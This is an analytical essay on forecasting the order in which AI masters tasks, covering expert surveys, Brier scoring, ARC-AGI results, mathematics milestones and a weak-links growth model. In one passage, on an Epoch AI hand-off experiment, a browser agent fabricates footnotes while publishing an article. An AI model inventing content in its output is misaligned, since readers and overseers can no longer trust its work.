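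The two did agree much better on whole occupations, as averaging tends to cancel out individual disagreements. But averaging also hides differences that matter for forecasting. An occupation has a β of 50% if AI could speed up every task but only with new software, or if a chatbot can already speed up half the tasks and nothing can help with the rest. The first occupation might change all at once when someone builds the tools, while the second might never change beyond that half. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers had fairly high exposure when every task counted equally, presumably because O\*NET lists the paperwork alongside the haircuts. Equal weighting may greatly understate how much the tasks AI can't do matter to a job.

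The scores also mix what AI can do with what people will let it do. The human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating the same kinds of task. Some, such as negotiations, would require several people to change their habits, while others, such as counseling, have rules or customs that call for a human. A rater who answers "no exposure" for counseling may mean that a model would do it badly or that nobody would allow it. E2 adds a guess about what software companies could build. Autor et al.'s *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* uses three earlier indices side by side and notes that each rests on different assumptions about AI's capabilities.

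Even perfectly accurate exposure scores would not show how models generalize. Writing and programming may both rank high because one general ability serves both, because the web is full of prose and code, or because AI companies trained hard on each. The scores would be the same in all three cases, so they can't replace repeated tests of models on work that no AI company trains for.

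## How well experts predicted the order

Exposure studies rank occupations, but researchers have also asked AI experts when AI would master particular tasks. Their answers give both dates and an order, and an expert can be right about one and wrong about the other. If an expert predicts that AI will master every task ten years later than it does, all the dates are wrong but the order is right. An expert who predicts that AI will master five tasks by 2026 is right about the pace if it masters five by then, even if they aren't the five the expert predicted.

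### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, 21% of those they contacted, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked about 32 milestones, from winning at Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems, and at least 24 respondents considered each one. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

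Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability of success within fixed periods, such as ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%.

Respondents disagreed far more about dates than about order. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years. Yet the two groups nearly agreed on the order in which four jobs would become automatable. Truck drivers and shop assistants came first, then surgeons, then AI researchers. Both groups expected surgery to become automatable decades before AI research, so both will be wrong if AI research comes first.

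### Scoring the forecasts in 2023

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked how many of the survey's 32 milestones AI had met by February 2023. The surveyed researchers' probabilities implied about nine, and Levermore judged that AI had met ten. His judgments were partly subjective, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

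He also calculated a Brier score, the standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25.

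Two versions of Levermore's article, both with the same date, give the researchers different scores, 0.19 and 0.21. His method converts every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and applying it to the milestone table in the second version gives 0.21. Changing the verdict on one milestone in the 10% group would lower the score to 0.19.

Levermore concluded that the researchers did fairly well, since making all their dates 1.5 times later or sooner gave worse scores, between 0.26 and 0.29. This supports that conclusion for the dates, but it is weaker evidence that they predicted the order well. Someone with no idea which milestones would be reached could have done almost as well, scoring 0.22 by expecting nine successes out of 32 and giving every milestone a 28% chance.

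To test how well the researchers had predicted the order, Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones once, and the score worsened to 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the researchers knew something about the order, but not much. AI had met four of the eight milestones they had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. There is about a one in five chance that eight milestones picked at random would include at least four that AI had met.

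### Laundry and theorems

By the end of 2026, much more of the order is known. The table covers eleven of the 32 milestones, drawn from games, language, mathematics and robotics. The predicted years are the median forecasts from 2016, and tied milestones share the average rank.

| Milestone | Predicted year | AI met it | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | 1 | 10 |
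| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Still open | 3 | 10 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | 4 | 10 |
| Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert | 2023 | By February 2023 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | By February 2023 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 7 | 3 |
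| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | 8 | 2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 9 | 6 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2026 | 10 | 7 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 | 11 | 8 |

Some of these dates are debatable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey of machine learning researchers, cites the superhuman poker program and Agent57, the system behind the Atari date. Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test, but the milestone covers all Atari games, and Levermore marked it as unmet. The Putnam date is inferred from the fact that by 2026 AI was proving results that specialists had failed to prove, whereas Putnam questions have known solutions. The theorem milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself,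 but people posed most of the problems it solved in 2026.

For the eleven milestones, rho is about −0.1, so the predicted order was no help. This assumes AI has still not mastered the two unmet games, but rho rises only to about 0.2 if it mastered both in 2024 without public notice. For the eight milestones that AI has definitely or arguably met, rho is about 0.8. The low overall rho comes mostly from three tasks that the researchers expected AI to master early but that it had not mastered years later.

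The figure depends on which milestones go into the table, so it is better to look at the largest single mistake. The researchers expected AI to do laundry in 5.6 years and prove publishable theorems in 43.4, but it proved the theorems first. The mistake looks larger in Levermore's table, which uses only the respondents who named years. At the median, they gave laundry a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026 and theorems a 10% chance.

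The survey asked only what a laboratory could do if it wanted to badly enough, and it is possible that one could have built a good enough laundry robot by now. Nobody can observe whether that is true. Lack of interest is probably a better excuse for Angry Birds, which has little commercial value, than for folding clothes, which companies have good reason to automate.

### The 2023 repeat

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions in the fall of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed 2,778 researchers, and each milestone received about 250 estimates. Compared with a similar survey a year earlier, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

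The date for machines that outperform people at every task moved much more, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, twice as far as those who named years for fixed probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116. If wording shifted every milestone by the same proportion, the order would stay the same, which is one reason to hope that order is easier to predict than dates.

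But the researchers' order still had the same fault. They expected robots to fold laundry within ten years. They put installing the electrical wiring in a new home 17 years away, publishable theorems 22 years away, and long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, 27 years away. That meant robots would replace electricians in about 2040 and the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until about 2050, but it was solved three years after they made the forecast.

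The survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, management, and arts and media completed the top five, which did not include construction and repair. Rankings of exposure to language models put computing and mathematical work near the top, almost the opposite of what the people who build AI predicted for their own profession.

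### Olympiad gold and benchmark scores

AI researchers may be poor forecasters despite their knowledge of AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened on four AI questions.

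| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A 2.3% forecast for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups gave the reading result the highest probability and the olympiad result the lowest, so they may have underrated formal reasoning in particular. This is only weak evidence, because the percentages also depend on how high a score each question involved.

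The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors did not all come from caution. They expected cheap green hydrogen and large-scale capture of carbon dioxide from the air much sooner than either arrived. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did worse than a program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the program either.

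### The expert panel and time horizons

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, whose forecasts should have benefited from these lessons. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because the model had solved five problems out of 15, two more than the earlier leading models had solved between them.

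The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

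The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. METR finds that 80% and 50% horizons follow very similar trends, and at a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. This is hard to check directly because METR replaced its tasks in November.

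Even people who follow these measurements closely underestimated how fast they would rise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for the year, including a 50% horizon of 24 hours by December. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated progress, at least on practical work. Naam compares *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast progress, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own internal research. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as either company's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. A forecaster can therefore underestimate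 progress on clean, checkable tasks while overestimating it on messy ones in the same year.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of the errors follow the same pattern. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The gap has since widened in both directions, with mathematics coming decades early and laundry years late. Mathematics has also surprised the institute's panel. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and only 23% of the experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Both happened in the fall of 2026.

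There is less evidence that experts overestimate progress in robotics. Laundry is the only robotics milestone in the table, and driving is a partial exception. The 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027. Waymo's progress with taxis suggests that forecast was not far off, so their mistake may have been about how soon robots could handle objects.

Recent news probably influenced the predictions. The 2016 survey opened about two months after AlphaGo's victory at Go, which may be why experts expected AI to master StarCraft and Angry Birds so soon. Experts were probably also influenced by the tendency to think one's own work is hard. Researchers know how difficult it is to write proofs and programs, but few have done manual work such as folding shirts for a living, so they may have underestimated its difficulty.

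The researchers may instead have pictured a separate machine for each milestone, which was a sensible assumption in 2016, before general models. Their dates for answering questions, writing essays and simple programming were only a few years too late, even though a few general language models did all three. But they had no way to foresee that developers could train the same models to prove theorems. If every skill had needed its own breakthrough, it would have been reasonable to put mathematics decades after essays.

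Some people got the order right. Erdil's evolutionary argument put mathematics and software early and plumbing late, but he made it in December 2024, when he could already observe language models. Moravec put theorem proving well before hand-eye coordination in 1998. The 2016 survey respondents collectively predicted the reverse, although his forecast was available to them.

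## What the remaining human advantages are worth to a forecaster

Instead of asking experts, a forecaster can list the tasks on which people still beat the best AI systems and treat them as the ones AI will master later. Each item rests on a test in which people did better than an AI system. But such lists have gone out of date quickly, partly because of how people compile them.

### The list in December 2026

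The table covers the main kinds of work that people still do better than AI, or still do although AI has caught up.

| Work | Dated measurement | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in difficult pictures | 2026: GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of questions that three people had each got right | Too little practice, or weak vision |
| Designing AI evaluations | November 2026: METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful | No quick way to check the result |
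| Writing a newsletter article | February 2026: an editor preferred to start again after two rounds of comments | No quick way to check the result |
| Long office jobs on a computer | June 2026: the best agent completed 20.6% | Poor reliability |
| Knowing when an answer is wrong | Early 2025: models' confidence was off by more than 70 points | Poor reliability |
| Housework | 2026: robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks | No capable body, and little data |
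| Screening for diabetic eye disease | November 2024: use in the US was still "nascent", eight years after AI matched eye doctors | Authorization, billing and habit |
| Professional Go | December 2026: people still compete, ten years after AlphaGo's win | Preference for people |

The confidence figure is nearly two years old, so newer models may have narrowed that gap. It comes from Margondai and colleagues, who report the calibration errors of the first models to take Humanity's Last Exam. For example, a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 8% right is off by 72 points. Margondai and colleagues also cite research that attributes overconfidence to training and tests that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, and developers could change those incentives.

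A newsletter article describes a small experiment at Epoch AI in which a researcher tried to hand three pieces of real work to AI. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the page's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from survey results, but after about forty comments the draft still contained too many small errors to be worth fixing. ChatGPT Atlas, which operates a web browser, copied a finished article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

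The researcher also estimated when AI would manage each task. The chances by the end of 2026 were 10% for building the web page at the first try, 5% for writing the article with two rounds of comments and 10% for publishing it. The researcher expected the chances to reach 50% in late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for publishing and about the end of 2028 for the article. The researcher found the article easier than the web page, yet expected AI to manage it later. Few lists of human advantages include dates, and without them nobody can score the list later.

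### Which causes concern capability

The first three rows reflect what developers have paid for as well as what models can do. AI could catch up in these areas without any new kind of system if someone collected the practice material or built a good checker.

Whether an AI can do a task depends on how reliably it has to do it. While ChatGPT was moving the article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that does such a job correctly nine times in ten has shown that it can do it, but somebody still has to watch. Whether humans or AI do better can also depend on the length of the work. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, according to Margondai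 and colleagues.

Robots lag behind people at housework because of both their software and their hardware. If a robot fails to fold laundry but a person steering it by remote control succeeds, its body is good enough and the problem is its software. If the person fails too, better AI won't help until someone builds better hands.

The last two rows don't depend on capability. A medical regulator or a billing code can keep a working system out of use, however much the model improves. djbinder points out that professional Go players can go on competing however strong the programs become, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematicians lack this protection, since a theorem is proved no matter who proves it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is less worried about his own work. He told Epoch AI in January 2026 that his job is to understand mathematics, that a proof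 is a test of understanding, and that AI "can't understand something for me." He added that whether the public would pay for that understanding is an open question.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is the best-documented attempt to measure what AI still lacks. Each version consists of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet built the first version from colored grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the series, calls its target the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that could learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. The 85% in the table is the score its contest required for the grand prize.

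| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| First AI scores | About 20% for the best contest entry in 2020 | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| Human baseline | 64.2% on average | 62% of attempts | Median number of moves among people who finished a level |
| First AI score above 85% | December 2024 | By December 2026 | September 2026, with OpenAI's memory settings |
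| Time since release | About 5 years | At most 21 months | 6 months |

In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable remaining human advantages. Their human baseline came from 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. Five months later the advantage was gone, even against AI systems running on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, using an open model on four graphics chips for twelve hours with no internet access. In that entry, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent revises the results.

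ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tried them, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the organizers expected people to keep an advantage because even an AI that finished a game would need many more moves than a person to learn it.

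Part of the early gap came from how ARC Prize ran the models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Keeping that reasoning, and letting the model condense long sessions, tripled the score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with its memory intact. With memory, it reached 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Contrary to the organizers' expectation, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

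A leading model that keeps its memory has little left to gain on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% under those conditions in December, while the best offline contest entry scored 72.56%. ARC Prize still reports results from the standard setup because that setup treats every company's model alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage without special memory. It also points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

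Each version showed a real gap, but the size of the gap did not predict how long it lasted. The version with the lowest first scores lasted the shortest time. The shrinking lifetimes may reflect spending and better models as much as the puzzles themselves, and three versions are too few to establish a trend.

### Daniel Litt's forecast

At the end of 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge described AI as "better at math than students but worse than professors." In the January interview, Litt gave good reasons to think AI's abilities might stay uneven for a long time. He thought research mathematics called for many different abilities. The few leading models solved much the same problems, so he suggested thinking of them as a single mathematician with particular strengths. They were good at inequalities, where writing code helps, but in algebraic geometry they mostly found something close in the literature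 and added a step or two. Unlike people, they couldn't get used to a new kind of mathematical object by playing with it; a developer had to train a new model. He and his interviewer discussed a future in which people moved toward whatever mathematics AI was bad at.

| Litt's forecast, January 2026 | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% or slightly more that by 2030 AI could regularly write papers worthy of the *Annals*, the top journal, for about $100,000 each | In February, Litt expected to lose his bet against this |
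| About 15% that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within ten years | Proved in under eleven months |
| No Millennium Prize problem solved by AI on its own within ten years | Open to argument, since Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann hypothesis |
| At most one Millennium Prize problem solved by anyone within ten years | Two solved |

The other problem was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann proof. Litt had already said in February, "I now expect to lose this bet," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

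Other forecasters, on the forecasting site Metaculus, were no closer. In July they expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users rarely update their answers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Within a week, the market price of P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

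Litt's reasoning held up better than his predicted dates. He expected a proof to imitate André Weil's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Alpöge describes his and Claude's proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which proves the same simpler version by a different route. Litt also said the main obstacle was the length of the work, and he would not be surprised to see good research once models could do six-month software projects. By March, public models were completing some programming projects that take people months, and advances in mathematics followed.

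His picture of unevenness held up less well, since OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of the subject. Success still varies greatly between problems, but outsiders can learn little from the failures. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

### Harder or merely neglected

A task can remain on a list of human advantages because developers tried it and failed, or because nobody has made a serious attempt. Suppose AI cannot yet do 100 tasks, but could master half of them if developers seriously tried. If developers try 60 chosen at random, AI should master about 30. Of the 70 tasks left, developers have tried and failed at about 30 and haven't tried the other 40, about 20 of which AI could master. So a serious attempt would succeed on about 29% of the remaining tasks, but a forecaster who has only the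 list can't tell which ones. A forecaster who also has a record of attempts could set aside the 30 failures as hard and give each of the other 40 a 50% chance of being mastered if seriously attempted.

Litt thinks many problems in mathematics are neglected, and that perhaps ten people understand even the wording of some of them. One famous question asks for an equation whose symmetries form a group called M23. He believes a "Manhattan project" would settle it and that it mainly lacks attention. So when an AI solves a problem, he takes it as evidence partly that the AI is capable and partly that the problem was easy. But he thinks this argument has a limit, because well-known conjectures seldom turn out to have very short proofs, which would happen more often if mathematicians had overlooked a lot of easy work.

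### How often items on a list survive

People who maintain these lists usually replace an item once AI masters it, which hides how quickly AI masters the items. The list below is invented, and today's date is December 2026.

| Task | Added | AI mastered it |
|---|---|---|
| A | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| B | December 2024 | March 2026 |
| C | December 2024 | October 2026 |
| D | December 2024 | Not yet |
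| E | December 2024 | Not yet |
| F | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| G | December 2025 | Not yet |
| H | June 2026 | Not yet |

The two-year survival rate is the share of tasks that AI has still not mastered two years after someone listed them. Two of the five tasks listed in December 2024, D and E, survive, so the rate is 40%.

None of the tasks on the current list (D, E, G and H) has fallen, so a reader who sees only that list would calculate a survival rate of 100%. Counting every task that was ever on the list gives 4/8, or 50%. That is still too high, because F, G and H have not had two full years to fall.

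A better method counts each newer task for as long as it has been on the list. Seven tasks, A to G, have had a full year, and five of them survived it. Of the four that have had a second year (B to E), two survived it. Multiplying 5/7 by 2/4 gives a two-year survival rate of 36%. With so few tasks, the difference between 36% and 40% is not meaningful, but both are far below the 100% suggested by a list from which mastered tasks have been removed.

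Epoch AI avoids this difficulty in its collection of open mathematics problems by keeping a dated public log of additions and removals. In July 2026, it expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed two. It credits AI with a solution only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it refused credit for one solution whose authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Under this rule, AI may get no credit for a problem it solved together with people, but the problem is no longer open, so a forecaster should record it separately instead of counting it as a human advantage.

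Even a perfect log gives a survival rate only for the kinds of tasks people choose to list. Testers tend to pick tasks that current models narrowly fail, and publishing a list draws developers' attention to those tasks. For both reasons, AI probably masters listed tasks sooner than other tasks.

### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should pay less attention to AI's present abilities. He accepts that extending a trend works well for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. But he argues that tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend, and forecasters fall back on imagining today's systems with fewer faults. Since he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks, he thinks these forecasters will badly underestimate progress.

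Erdil's evidence is a series of earlier mistakes, starting with Frey and Osborne's assumption that people must be able to specify a problem before it can be automated. Later, economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics or question answering. Erdil makes a similar criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and a productivity gain of about 18%, which gives about 0.8% more output over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better chatbots but far too low for systems that can do new things.

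Erdil prefers to start from the brain, whose existence shows that a machine with the same resources can do every task a person can. As in his evolutionary argument, developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one takes at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous limit on what evolution could have used, and that developers have already used up to 10³⁰. He treats the algorithm as equally likely to be found at each power of ten in between. If developers use a thousand times more operations by 2030, they will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this for caution.

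This calculation is a weak basis for a date because nobody knows the upper limit on the number of operations the search needed. If the limit were 10³⁶, the same method would give 50% instead of 20%. The examples are also one-sided. Moravec reasoned from the brain's computing power too, and expected general-purpose household robots by 2010. The experience of the Epoch AI researcher who tried to hand over three tasks is another reason for caution. Once AI takes over one part of a job, such as preparing podcast questions, the difficulty shifts to another, such as asking good follow-up questions on the spot. People often don't notice these obstacles until they reach them, so forecasts that reduce a job to one skill tend to be too early.

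Erdil's objection to simple trends is still sound. A trend fitted to the first ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been useless, because the leading models went from under 1% to 99.9% in six months. But robots have been poor at housework for decades, and in March 2026 a forecaster could have described both housework and the ARC-AGI-3 games as tasks AI could barely do. Erdil's method gives a reason to expect AI to master both eventually, and a weaker reason to expect it to master the games first, since it can play a game any number of times.

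### Why the last tasks matter even when few remain

Economists have a use for the list that doesn't depend on predicting what falls next. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a collection of tasks that people need in combination, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one task can replace another, and they assume that it is below 1. Leaving out differences in the tasks' importance, total output is

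Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. If σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1, and the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ).

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. Machines then do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities, while people do the other 10% as before. The automated tasks contribute 1/∞, or zero, to the average, and the rest contribute 0.1 × 1. Total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and no improvement to the machines can raise it further. If the machines were only ten times as productive as people, output would already reach 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3.

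The limit is higher if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, as they can in Jones and Tonetti's model. If each remaining task then has ten times as many people, and they all do it equally well, its output is 10.

| Share of tasks automated without limit | Output if people stay in their old tasks | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
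| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Going from 90% to 95% of tasks automated halves the number of tasks left and doubles the limit in the middle column. A forecaster of economic growth should therefore care more about the few tasks left than about how well AI does the others. The reason a task is left matters less. If the law requires a person to sign off on every building plan, that requirement holds back construction just as a missing skill would. Leaving professional Go to humans doesn't hold back other industries, because none of them needs its output.

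Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, nearly all the productivity growth of US private business between then and 2023 would have been lost. They project that growth will speed up slowly, with output per person only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. For the first 75 years, a scenario in which AI eventually does everything and income explodes looks very similar to one in which a small set of tasks always needs people and growth ends up slow.

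They describe these numbers as very preliminary. The weakest input is their measure of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT what share of each industry's tasks machines had taken over. They also base the speed of future automation largely on that history. If AI takes over paid work much faster than machines did between 1950 and 2023, growth would speed up sooner than they estimate, but the tasks that still needed people would continue to limit output.
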